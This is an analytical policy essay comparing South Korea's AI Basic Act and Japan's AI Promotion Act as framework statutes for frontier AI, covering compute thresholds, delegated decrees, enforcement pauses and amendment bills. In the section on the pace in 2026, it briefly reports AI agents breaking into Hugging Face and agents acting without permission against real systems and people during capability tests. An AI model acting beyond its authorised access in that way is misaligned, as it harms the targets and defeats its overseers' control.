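# Framework statutes and the regulation of frontier AI risk: Korea, Japan and the alternatives

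## What is a framework statute, and why might frontier AI need one?

A framework statute is a law that sets aims, principles and institutions and leaves most of the working rules to instruments that the government makes later. Lawyers in South Korea and Japan call such a law a "basic act" or "basic law", and the two parliaments have passed dozens of them, on subjects including education, disaster relief, small business and outer space. Both countries have now taken much the same approach to artificial intelligence. Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in 2025, and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Other governments have reason to watch, because developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) release new ones every few months, and a parliament may need years to amend a statute.

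A government could instead choose a detailed statute that sets out duties, thresholds and penalties in its own text, so only parliament can change them. Or it could rely on voluntary rules, where a ministry or industry body publishes good practice and companies choose whether to follow it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating such instruments as interchangeable. Voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a binding law, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

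Much of the world's AI policy is still voluntary. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

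### What a basic act contains

Japan enacted its first basic law, on education, in 1947, and South Korea followed in 1966 with one on small and medium enterprises. By 2006 South Korea had 43, almost half of them passed since 2000, according to *기본법의 입법모델연구* (Park 2006), a study of basic laws for the Korea Legislation Research Institute. Park found that most of their provisions set out programmes and exhortations. They give ministries tasks, plans and committees, but hardly ever give citizens rights or companies duties. Where rights and duties come up, a basic law usually sets a general direction and leaves the substance to a separate "individual act", which parliament must also pass.

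Japanese officials describe basic laws in nearly the same way. A ministry briefing sheet, MLIT's *「基本法」とは* ("What is a 'basic law'?"), counts 38 in force and explains that a basic law has the same formal force as any other statute but takes a kind of precedence over other laws in its field. In practice, it guides legislators when they write or revise individual acts and ministries when they interpret them, according to *What Do Basic Acts Lead To?* (2020) by the Japanese health think tank HGPI.

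Japan's AI law fits this tradition better than South Korea's. It does not have "basic" in its title, but it comes close to the classic form because it relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure, and has no penalties for private companies. Park had noticed that "promotion acts" often share the features of basic acts, and that the choice of title depends largely on whoever drafts the bill. South Korea's law is called a basic act but goes well beyond the classic form. It puts duties directly on companies, and the government can enforce them with corrective orders and fines, as the law firm Shin & Kim notes in its summary.

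The AI Basic Act also delegates differently from the tradition that Park describes, in which parliament takes the second step by passing an individual act. Under the AI Basic Act, the second step is mostly a government decree. People who praise or attack the Korean act as a "framework" law usually mean this transfer of rule-making power, and this is the sense that matters for frontier AI.

### From statute to guideline

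South Korean law has five levels, from the Constitution at the top to administrative rules at the bottom, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Korean Legislation System*. Four instruments contain most of the rules on AI.

| Instrument | Who makes it | How strongly it binds | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | National Assembly | Binds everyone, within the Constitution | Safety duties for the most compute-intensive systems |
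| Enforcement decree | President, with cabinet approval and no vote in parliament | Binds everyone, within the limits of the act | The compute threshold that triggers those duties |
| Notice | The responsible minister | Binds companies where a higher law expressly delegates the point | Technical criteria for meeting the duties |
| Guideline | The ministry | Does not bind by itself | Safety guidelines of 22 January 2026 |

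Ministerial ordinances come between the decree and the notice, but they matter less here.

Each level of rules needs authority from the level above it. Article 75 of the Constitution lets the President issue decrees on matters that an act has delegated with a specific scope, and on whatever is needed to execute an act (reprinted in *행정규칙 입안심사 기준*, the Ministry of Government Legislation's handbook on drafting administrative rules). The National Assembly therefore cannot tell the President to regulate AI as he or she sees fit. A decree also may not contradict its act. According to the government's Korean Law Information Center, the Supreme Court makes the final decision on whether a challenged decree or lower rule is lawful, while the Constitutional Court judges acts.

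The line between a notice and a guideline is harder to see, because officials class both as administrative rules. The Ministry of Government Legislation's *행정규칙 일반론*, the general chapter of the same handbook, applies that class to any such instrument, whatever its name. Their legal force depends on delegation. *행정규칙 입안･심사 원칙*, the handbook's chapter on drafting principles, allows a ministry to put detailed criteria about people's rights and duties into an administrative rule only where a higher law expressly delegates that task to it. A company therefore breaks the law if it disregards a notice backed by such a delegation. A guideline is only the ministry's advice on how to comply, though ignoring it would be risky.

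Administrative rules are the lowest level of Korean regulation and also the most numerous. A 2022 opinion piece, Asia Business Daily's *The Importance of Administrative Rules for Substantive Rule of Law*, put their number at about 19,000 and argued that they affect daily life more than the laws above them. AI regulation seems likely to follow the same pattern. The act offers "scant detail" on the scope of its obligations, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, and companies had to wait for the decree and the guidelines to learn much of what it meant for them. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* records that the ministry released its safety guidelines on the day the act took effect.

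### Training compute, and why a threshold ages

Whether safety duties apply to a model usually depends on its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. By this estimate, training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP.

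The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Korean decree sets its threshold for what it calls high-performance AI ten times higher, at 10^26; operators of such systems may have to run a risk management plan, protect users and report the results to the ministry, according to the law firm Cooley's guide, *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). California's SB 53, a state law on frontier developers, also uses 10^26.

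These figures are total numbers of operations, but commentators sometimes mistake them for speeds. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, for example, gives the Korean threshold in operations per second. A machine that did 10^26 operations per second would be about 16 million times faster than ABCI 3.0, a Japanese public supercomputer with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips and a stated peak of 6.22 x 10^18 operations per second. At that peak, ABCI 3.0 would need about 186 days to carry out a total of 10^26 operations, and a real training run would take longer because no run keeps its chips at full speed.

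Regulators like training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because models with more of it have tended to be more capable. But it stands in for capability only at a given state of the art. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2026 then takes a third of that in 2027, and a ninth in 2028:

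10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP

At this rate, a developer in 2028 could match the capability of a 2026 model at the Korean threshold with about a ninth of the compute, and would owe none of the duties that depend on that threshold. A year later, the same capability would take about 3.7 x 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold too. The tenfold gap between the two thresholds equals about two years of progress.

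Nobody knows the true rate well. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. This is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Applied to the example, that range puts the 2028 figure between 3.6 x 10^24 and 3.0 x 10^25 FLOP, an eightfold spread after only two years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain depends on the scale of training, so small models have improved far more slowly than the average implies. Both papers measure past progress, so a legislator writing an automatic yearly reduction into a statute would be guessing at the future rate.

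Advocates of lower thresholds tend to overlook that, as companies spend more on training, more models cross any fixed threshold, including models that are no longer near the frontier. A government should lower its threshold over time if it wants to cover a particular dangerous capability, but raise it if it wants to cover only the few most advanced models. A fixed threshold serves neither aim, and whether a change to it is an improvement depends on which aim the law has.

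### The pace in 2026

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about three months after the Korean act took effect. In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own through software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Schwab and colleagues report that in the same month the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of agents acting without permission against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. Because the tests were designed to push models hard, the count doesn't show how often such events happen in ordinary use. But the agents acted on real targets, before any product launch at which a regulator might have stepped in.

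Capabilities also spread quickly from the first developer to others. Prabhakar and colleagues summarise independent assessments that placed the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models by mid-2026. They also cite a fall of more than 280-fold in the cost of querying a system at a fixed level of performance between late 2022 and late 2024. The short lag is the more awkward problem for lawmakers, because a government worried by a new capability has perhaps half a year before a second group of companies, in another jurisdiction, can offer something similar.

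Laws take longer to put in place. The text of the Korean act was public for more than a year before the act took effect, and the ministry then announced a grace period of at least one more year for investigations and fines. Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face break-in both happened during that period.

### Two claims about delegation

Supporters of delegation argue that statutes are hard to change. The Ministry of Government Legislation's *입법의 필요성 판단과 입법 형식의 선택*, which advises on when to legislate, notes that an enacted rule stays in force until it is repealed or amended by the proper procedure. The ministry is concerned there with over-regulation, but an outdated safety threshold would persist for the same reason. A parliament that put thresholds in the statute would have to reopen the law every couple of years, and each time opponents could try to renegotiate the rest of it. With a framework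 statute, parliament debates once whether developers owe safety duties and to whom, and officials with technical staff keep the thresholds current. The advantage is greatest after a serious incident, because a government that already holds the power can begin to tighten the rules at once, without first finding a majority. The duties are also binding, unlike voluntary commitments, and the act and the courts limit what ministers can do.

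Critics reply that a minister can weaken the rules as quickly as strengthen them. A minister who can cut the threshold to 10^25 can raise it to 10^27 by the same procedure. Leaving the threshold unchanged requires no procedure and, relative to a fixed level of capability, loosens the rule a little every month. Companies read decrees and notices closely because their costs depend on them, but voters do not read them. The ministry may also have divided aims. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US International Trade Administration, describes a framework that combines industrial promotion with baseline obligations. After an election, a new government inherits all these powers and may want to use them quite differently. Park identified the general weakness twenty years ago, noting that abstract provisions leave the government wide discretion and that rivalry between ministries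 can undermine an act's purpose during implementation.

In December 2025, South Korea's science ministry refused calls to suspend the AI act's obligations and kept its draft decree largely unchanged, but it announced flexible enforcement and a temporary halt to fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). Critics will see the halt as exactly the kind of discretion that worries them, while supporters will call it a sensible way to introduce a new law. It will not be clear who is right until the halt ends and the ministry has to choose whether to start enforcing the act.

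Both sides accept that a decree is quicker to change than a statute. They disagree about how officials will use that speed, which depends on the particular government and its record. Whoever writes frontier AI rules, whether in Seoul, Tokyo, Brussels or Washington, has to answer the same four questions.

The power to change a rule may belong to a parliament, a cabinet, a single minister or an independent agency, and it often differs between the threshold, the duties and the penalty ceiling (the highest fine that the statute allows). The time a change takes runs from the first proposal to the day on which companies must comply. If officials could use a power in three months but have never used it in under two years, two years is the better estimate for planning. The direction in which the rules have moved since the law passed also matters, and delays and suspended fines count as movement along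 with formal amendments because they affect companies in the same way. Courts, legislators and rival ministries can all block a minister who wants to loosen a safety rule, but most of them can also block attempts to tighten it.

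## What can the Korean government change without parliament, and has it done so?

South Korea's AI Basic Act deals with the most powerful AI systems in a single article. According to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, a summary from a legal publisher, Article 32 requires operators of systems above a training compute threshold to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life. The National Assembly wrote the duty into the Act but left the threshold to a presidential decree, and it divided most of the Act's other rules in a similar way.

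| Matter | What the act settles | What the government settles |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes safety duties | Operators of systems above a level of training compute (Article 32) | The level, by decree |
| Content of the duties | Manage risks over the life cycle and report the results | Methods, documents and deadlines, by notice |
| High-impact AI | Ten fields of use, including energy, medical devices and hiring (Article 2) | Further fields, by decree |
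| Investigations and orders | The ministry's power to investigate and to order corrections (Article 40) | Whether and when to use it |
| Fines | A ceiling of 30 million won (Article 43) | The amount in each case, up to the ceiling |

High-impact AI is a separate category from high-performance AI and is defined by a system's purpose rather than its size. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (translated in 2025 by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre) allows a decree to add other fields with a significant impact on life, physical safety or basic rights. The government could perhaps add the operation of critical computer networks, which would cover some uses of frontier models without changing the compute threshold. The duties would then apply to products in that field, not to the models themselves.

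Science ministry officials said at a briefing in January 2026 that they would fine a company only if it ignored a corrective order, The Korea Herald reported. A developer that skips its risk assessment would therefore not be fined until the ministry had investigated, issued an order and found that the developer had ignored it. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$20,300), regardless of the company's size or home country.

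### Is 10^26 FLOP enough?

Under Article 23(1) of the draft decree, the safety duties applied to an AI system only if it met two conditions, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. Its training had to take at least 10^26 FLOP, the threshold most summaries of the decree quote, and it also had to meet criteria that the science minister publishes in a notice, taking into account the state of the technology and the degree of risk.

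The American law firm Baker Botts describes the drafts that the ministry released on 8 September 2025 less consistently in *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. In one passage it combines the compute threshold with additional risk criteria, but in another the duties cover systems above 10^26 FLOP "or otherwise designated" as frontier or high-risk. A minister could bring in a small but dangerous model only if designation alone is enough. If a model must also exceed the threshold, the minister's criteria can only leave large models out.

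The "and" reading is very probably right, because the act delegates the setting of a training compute level, and a decree that reached systems below that level would exceed its authority. The ministry seems to agree. ZDNet Korea's *시행 두 달만 재정비 나선 AI기본법…배포자·딥페이크·안전성 등 '수술대'* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the ministry gave a switch from compute to actual risk as an example of a change that would require amending the act. SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"* reports that at its January briefing the ministry said it would weigh 10^26 FLOP together with a system's design goals and level of risk.

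The two conditions also help to explain why the ministry said that no existing model, in Korea or abroad, met the criteria, in the same week that officials presented the safety duties for frontier AI as a world first. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, used about 4.6 x 10^26 FLOP, well above the compute threshold in place when the act took effect. But because the notice adds other criteria, the ministry could accept Epoch's estimate and still conclude that Grok 3 did not meet them all.

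It may instead have given no weight to the figure, which is an outside estimate. SBS's wording, that practically no model had reached the standard, fits either explanation. The ministry also said that a company would need tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that train AI models) running for months to reach the threshold, so no Korean company was affected in practice. That estimate holds up if each chip sustains 4 x 10^14 operations per second, since 30,000 chips would then need about 96 days to perform 10^26 operations. But 100,000 chips would need only 29 days, and the largest American developers have clusters at least that big, so the hardware requirement does not explain why no American models are in the category.

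Compute is also difficult to measure. At a National Assembly round table in January, a specialist from the Startup Alliance network objected that operators can hardly measure cumulative compute for a whole system, and asked for a test that applies to models, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 시행 보름 앞으로…업계 '준비 부족' 토로*. A company that builds a service on someone else's model usually doesn't know how much compute was used to train it. The draft guidelines described by Baker Botts list theoretical estimates, statistical estimates and hardware logs as methods, but only the developer has the logs.

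If the ministry did rely on its extra criteria in January, the minister's notice determines whether Korea's frontier rules apply to anyone, and the compute threshold in the decree is only a minimum requirement. This is legally odd because Article 32 delegates the setting of a compute level, but the decree adds a further condition that narrows the duty and lets a minister decide how far. The companies best placed to challenge the decree in court benefit from the exemption, so the courts may never rule on it.

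The ministry has also read the high-impact category narrowly. Its officials would apply it only where no human intervenes in the decision, and SBS reported that they think only vehicles at level 4 of driving automation or above currently qualify. Article 2, in CSET's translation, has no such condition and covers AI systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in the listed fields. When the act took effect, the ministry counted no model in the high-performance category and no domestic service in the high-impact one.

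### How long a change takes

To amend the decree, the ministry drafts a text, consults other ministries and publishes it for comment. The Administrative Procedures Act normally requires a comment period of at least 40 days. The ministry allowed 40 days for the original decree, until 22 December 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. After the comment period, the Ministry of Government Legislation checks the draft, the cabinet approves it and the President promulgates it.

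The original decree took effect 71 days after the ministry announced the comment period and 136 days after a draft became public in September. A 2026 amendment was scheduled to take 61 days, from publication on 21 May to the planned start on 21 July, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Two months is therefore a tested minimum for an uncontroversial change, but four or five months seems a safer guess for a contested one.

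A notice does not go to the cabinet, and its comment period is normally 20 days, so a minister with a finished text could revise the risk criteria in a month or two. If the matter is urgent, the government can shorten the comment period for a decree or a notice, or in some cases skip it.

Under the Framework Act on Administrative Regulations, a ministry that creates or strengthens a regulation must analyse its effects and submit it to the government's regulatory review committee, but a ministry that relaxes one does not have to. The review adds weeks rather than years, but it makes rules slightly easier to relax than to tighten.

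Guidelines require the least procedure, but revising them has not been quick. In September 2026 the ministry was revising its two guidelines on high-impact AI, according to 이 (2026), in *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화*. It aimed to finish in January 2027 and publish by the end of June at the latest. The revision may therefore take four to nine months, although the ministry can amend a decree in 61 days. Little of the delay is due to legal procedure, because the ministry is still collecting cases and deciding what the guidelines should say.

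### Three changes a minister might want

The science minister can lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the European figure, by decree and without parliament, but that change alone might achieve nothing. If the criteria in the notice already exclude a model at 4.6 x 10^26 FLOP, they will probably exclude most models with a tenth of that compute, so the minister would have to revise the notice too. A new notice could also bring in the largest models by itself, even if the decree's threshold stayed at 10^26. The lower threshold would make much difference only if the ministry's real reason in January was doubt about Epoch's estimate.

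A test before release is a harder case because the phrase can mean two things. Article 32 already requires operators to assess risks throughout a system's life cycle, including before launch. A notice could probably require operators to complete particular tests before release as part of that assessment. The draft guidelines recommend red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and the minister could make such a recommendation binding by moving it into the notice.

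A licence requirement would need an amendment to the act. It would forbid release until the ministry or its AI Safety Institute approves the results, and Article 32 doesn't mention such a restriction on a company's business. A notice can't impose that restriction unless the act delegates the power to do so. Corrective orders under Article 40 can't replace a licence because they come after a breach.

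Under the draft safety notice, an operator would submit its first results three months after confirmation that its system was in scope, and then once a year. It would also report within one month of a material change or new risk, and within seven days of a serious incident. The ministry could therefore receive its first assessment of a model long after the public had started using it. The minister could set an earlier deadline by notice. The ministry would then learn of a dangerous model sooner, but it would still have no power to hold back the launch.

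Only parliament can raise the maximum fine above 30 million won, an amount that is trivial for a large developer. On its own, the government can therefore apply the rules to more companies or require more of them, but it cannot make disobedience expensive. If a developer ignored an order and paid the fine, the ministry's remaining influence would come from publicity and from the company's wish to stay on good terms with a government that also buys AI services.

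### The pause on enforcement

The grace period suspends investigations as well as fines, according to the ministry's own officials, though accounts differ on whether it covers investigations. On 6 January 2026 Choi Woo-seok, who heads the ministry's division for AI safety and trust, told the round table in the National Assembly that the ministry would defer both fines and fact-finding investigations for at least a year. Two weeks later, at the briefing that The Korea Herald covered, the ministry again promised not to investigate or impose sanctions, and to offer consultation and education instead.

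A regulator that suspends fines but not investigations can still demand documents and inspect companies. Pausing investigations stops this fact-finding and also prevents new fines, because an investigation is the first step towards a fine.

The pause is a promise about how officials will use their powers. The powers remain, since Articles 40 and 43 are in the current version of the act (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). The ministry could presumably end the pause by announcement, and it can extend it just as easily. Officials said in January that an extension would depend on international standards and market conditions. They did not mention accidents or the capabilities of new models, which a safety regulator would be expected to watch.

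Some people in Korean politics and business wanted to suspend the rules themselves. In April 2026 Choi Min-hee, a member of the governing Democratic Party who chaired the National Assembly's science committee, rejected the idea. She argued that the law should first run for a year, and that a suspension should be discussed only if companies then found even minimal rules unworkable (ZDNet Korea, *AI기본법 규제유예 안된다...가이드라인 없으면 기업 위험*, 2026). Lee Hai-min, of a smaller party, agreed and added that companies face more risk without guidelines than with them. So the legislature, or at least its responsible committee, was defending the duties after the ministry had stopped enforcing them.

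The pause's minimum one-year term ends on 22 January 2027. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of whether the government would extend the pause or let it lapse.

### What the government did in 2026

The ministry started a review early, convening a study group of academics, industry representatives and civil society on 25 March, two months after the act took effect. The group's opening list of possible amendments included the switch from compute to actual risk, a narrower definition of high-impact AI, a narrower scope for deepfake labels and a duty to publish impact assessments of public-sector systems. These were examples from earlier consultations, and some would narrow the rules while the publication duty would add to them. The plan was to have drafts by June, merge them in the third quarter, and in the fourth bring them before the presidential AI strategy committee and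 carry out the reforms.

In the meantime the government amended the decree, but the changes had little to do with safety. The National Assembly had revised the act on 30 December 2025, before it took effect, and the parts on public-sector use of AI needed a decree to supply the details. The draft that Shin & Kim describe added groups including job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region to the list of people who count as disadvantaged in access to AI. It also set up a procedure for identifying AI products that public buyers should consider first. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported the same two subjects when the changes took effect on 21 July.

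By September there was an international debate about slowing AI development. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon responded that Korea was in no position to slow down and spoke instead of combining speed with responsibility, 이 reported. His ministry presented the revision of the high-impact guidelines as part of that approach, saying that clear rules for risky fields would let the rest of the industry move faster. By then, companies had made only about ten requests to confirm whether their services were high-impact.

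On 6 November, the strategy committee held its first full session since February (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*). It approved a framework for future AI legislation, a set of task forces and a data-sharing system for public bodies, according to OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련*. The three items did not include a new test for high-performance AI, though the ministry's timetable had some weeks left. One task force will prepare for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by proposing ten additions to the national AI action plan by June 2027. Another will work on resilience against cyber attacks, with a deadline in March.

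Under the committee's framework, the government is to respond at once where it has confirmed a risk to life, physical safety or basic rights and the law has a clear gap. This rule is sensible for ordinary products but suits frontier models less well, because the risk may be confirmed only by the accident the rule was meant to prevent.

As of early December, the ministry had not publicly named any model as high-performance AI or announced a lower threshold or wider criteria.

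### Nine bills in six weeks

Members of the National Assembly were more active, filing nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, as counted in 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. In the last of these, which matters most for frontier AI, Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine colleagues proposed letting the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety. They argued that powerful new models had made such threats real, while the act had only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate system for dangerous models or cyber threats.

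Because the decree joins its criteria with "and", a model must meet the compute threshold as well as any criteria in the minister's notice. The minister therefore cannot currently cover a model that reached a dangerous capability with 3 x 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, whatever the notice contains. Kim's bill would close this gap by letting the state designate models on grounds of risk.

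Two other bills deal with security. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party filed one on 25 June, weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It would require operators to set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. The other, from Chae Hyun-il, also a Democrat, would require public bodies to carry out a security review before they use AI. Of the remaining proposals, one would exempt light image editing from labelling, another would divide labelling duties between developers and service providers, and others concern training data, AI that manages workers, and child protection.

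On 7 August, seven of the nine bills were with the science committee and two were still at the public notice stage. By early December, no vote had been reported on Kim Sung-won's bill or the other two security bills. Competition for the committee's time is heavy. OhmyNews reports 477 bills mentioning AI from the start of this parliament in 2024 to 19 October 2026, a monthly rate about 4.7 times that of the previous parliament. The strategy committee sorted 274 of them by purpose, putting 157 under developing or spreading AI, 102 under preventing misuse, and only 15 under safety and trust.

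Parliament has passed two sets of substantive amendments to the act in under a year. The first was the revision of December 2025. *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (이, 2026) reports that the second, which obliges publicly funded projects to supply their training data to a national data hub, cleared the cabinet on 13 October and takes effect in April 2027. The government changed its decree once in that time, and only because parliament had given it something to implement. The usual case for delegation assumes that the executive acts faster than the legislature, but in Korea's first year the legislature changed its text more often. However, these amendments covered subjects that few people oppose, and a bill that puts new burdens on powerful companies may take much longer.

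The November framework should help Kim's bill a little, since the government now prefers amending the AI Basic Act to creating stand-alone laws. But the government also plans separate legislation for defence and national security, which lie outside the act. A ministry that disliked the bill could argue that the bill's security provisions belong in that legislation.

### Restraint, or a power left unused?

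The ministry presents its approach as restraint. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, told reporters in January that "the legislation didn't pass because it's perfect," but because the discussion needed a foundation. Choi Woo-seok made a related point in March, saying that rules need careful design because they are hard to undo, according to ZDNet Korea's *조항 손질 나선 AI 기본법…"미래 세대 보호·신뢰 회복까지 담아야"* (2026).

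This is persuasive for most of the act. The ministry estimates that the law covers about 1,800 Korean companies, and many are small. As late as November, a lawyer at a large Korean law firm was complaining that nobody could tell which duties fell on whom, or who would be liable if an AI system acted by itself and caused harm (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Fining companies under rules that their own lawyers can't interpret would be unfair, and would probably turn them against the law altogether.

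The argument for holding back is much weaker for frontier models. Choi's warning applies better to a statute than to a notice, which a minister can withdraw by the same short procedure used to issue it. Uncertainty among small firms is hardly relevant either, because wider criteria would affect only a handful of very large developers, most of them foreign. A government that holds back in order to learn also needs a way to learn. The ministry learns about high-impact AI by answering companies' questions and collecting cases, and it rewrites its guidelines as it does so. But the frontier category is empty, so no operators file reports, and in the ten months from January the ministry learned nothing about frontier risk from its own rules.

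The ministry may reasonably not want to revise criteria that could soon disappear, since the study group may recommend replacing the compute test. But replacing it requires a vote in parliament, and nobody has announced a timetable. Meanwhile, the ministry can already take account of risk through the existing notice. The minister's remark about not slowing down suggests more simply that the government did not want to burden frontier developers while Korea was trying to catch up with them.

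A restrained ministry could have written criteria that covered five or six models, promised not to fine anyone in the first year, and read the reports as they came in. Developers would have had to file some paperwork, much of which they already produce for other governments. The ministry would have needed a notice from one minister and perhaps two months of procedure. The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April and the Hugging Face break-in in July were both good occasions to begin.

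## Why is Japan returning to its parliament for binding powers?

In the autumn of 2026 Japanese ministers decided that they wanted binding safety rules for the most capable models, but the AI Promotion Act gives them no power to make any. They now plan to ask the Diet, Japan's parliament, to amend the act in 2027, less than two years after it took full effect on 1 September 2025. Korea's science ministry, by contrast, could bring frontier developers under its rules with a notice, but has chosen not to.

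### What the act allows

The act, which the Diet passed on 28 May 2025, created an AI Strategy Headquarters. The prime minister chairs it and every cabinet minister is a member. The act also requires the government to adopt a Basic Plan for AI and, under Article 13, to prepare a guideline on proper development and use. According to the Cabinet Office's summary of the draft, *ＡＩ法に基づく指針骨子（案）の概要*, the guideline is meant to encourage companies and citizens to act voluntarily.

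The government relies on Article 16 to deal with individual companies. It can collect information on trends in AI and analyse cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights or interests. It can then respond with guidance, advice, information and "other necessary measures", as the news site 日本時事新聞 explains in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). Under Article 7, businesses that use AI are expected to cooperate with government policy. Neither article carries a penalty, so a company that ignores a question from the government risks only damage to its reputation.

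The phrase "other necessary measures" does not authorize fines. Under Article 11 of Japan's Cabinet Act, a cabinet order (roughly equivalent to a Korean enforcement decree) cannot impose duties unless a statute delegates that power. The AI Promotion Act leaves some details of the strategy headquarters to cabinet order, but it delegates nothing on safety duties, so a Japanese minister has no threshold to lower or notice to rewrite.

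Supplementary Article 2 tells the government to review how the act is working, in light of international trends and changes in society, and to take whatever measures it finds necessary. The article sets no date, so a government content with the act could have put the review off for years.

### Why the act has no penalties

In February 2024, before the act, four lawyers and a law professor working with the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's project team on AI proposed binding rules for frontier developers in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that existing sector laws, such as those on medical devices or vehicles, cover companies that offer or use AI in a particular field, but not the developers of general-purpose models. The only instrument aimed at those developers was the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary G7 guidelines. The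 group also noted that Europe, the United States and China were moving towards legal rules for frontier models.

Two months later, however, the Liberal Democratic Party's AI white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (自民党, 2024), based its approach on voluntary action, with only the minimum necessary binding law. In its subtitle, the party promised to make Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world. In May, a government paper, *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (AI戦略チーム, 2024), still had a separate section on developers of high-impact, high-risk AI. By December, that category was absent from the Cabinet Office's summary of the planned bill, which lists principles, general responsibilities, a plan and a headquarters.

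*中間とりまとめ* (2025), the February interim report of the government's AI Strategy Council and its study group on AI regulation, argues that penalties make a rule easier to enforce but can also hold back the regulated field. A rule with penalties also needs a clear scope, which takes time to work out, so such a law is slow to adapt. Guidelines can follow the technology quickly but depend on companies' goodwill. The report presents a statute that states responsibilities without penalties as a middle course, because putting a duty in law has some effect on companies even without penalties. It concludes that legal regulation should be limited to matters where voluntary effort cannot be expected to work.

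Part of the case for a law without penalties was that Japanese companies take compliance very seriously. The group thought a new regulation might make them give up research or products that it did not forbid. This is a plausible reason for regulating Japanese companies lightly, but it applies less to frontier models, which those companies mostly do not make. The same report notes that most of the generative AI used in Japan comes from foreign providers, whose cooperation may be hard to obtain.

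The group knew about the risks that now worry the government. Its report mentions the use of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and leaves further study of these to the security ministries. One table lists the existing Japanese laws that deal with each AI risk. It lists several for fraud, defamation, faulty products and computer viruses, but none for the risk that humans lose control of an artificial general intelligence.

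Public opinion would have allowed a stricter law. The report cites a KPMG survey of about 17,000 people in 17 countries, in which 77 percent of Japanese respondents wanted AI to be regulated. Only 13 percent thought current rules were enough to make AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

### What changed quickly

The Basic Plan is the act's most flexible instrument. The government adopted the first one in December 2025, within four months of the act's full entry into force. On 19 December Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae asked for a fuller version by the following summer, according to the Cabinet Office's discussion paper *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026). Working groups met in February and March, a draft was open for comment in June, and the government had revised the plan by July.

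Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April, in the middle of this timetable. The prime minister had set the schedule four months earlier, so the revision was not a response to Mythos. The revision shows that the government can rewrite its AI policy in about seven months, but we still don't know how fast it could do so in response to an unexpected model.

Most of the revision was about economic growth. The working groups dealt with investment, regulatory reform, skills, human abilities in an age of AI, data, and Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tests models and advises the government. Of these topics, only AISI bears directly on frontier safety. The December plan had already promised to roughly double the institute's staff immediately, using its much larger British counterpart as the benchmark. The working group on AISI added that the institute should be able to assess for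 itself whether a new model could be badly misused.

More staff will help, but AISI still needs access to the models. According to the discussion paper, AISI is expected to evaluate new products from companies that have signed memoranda of cooperation. If a developer has not signed one, AISI can presumably test its model only after its public release.

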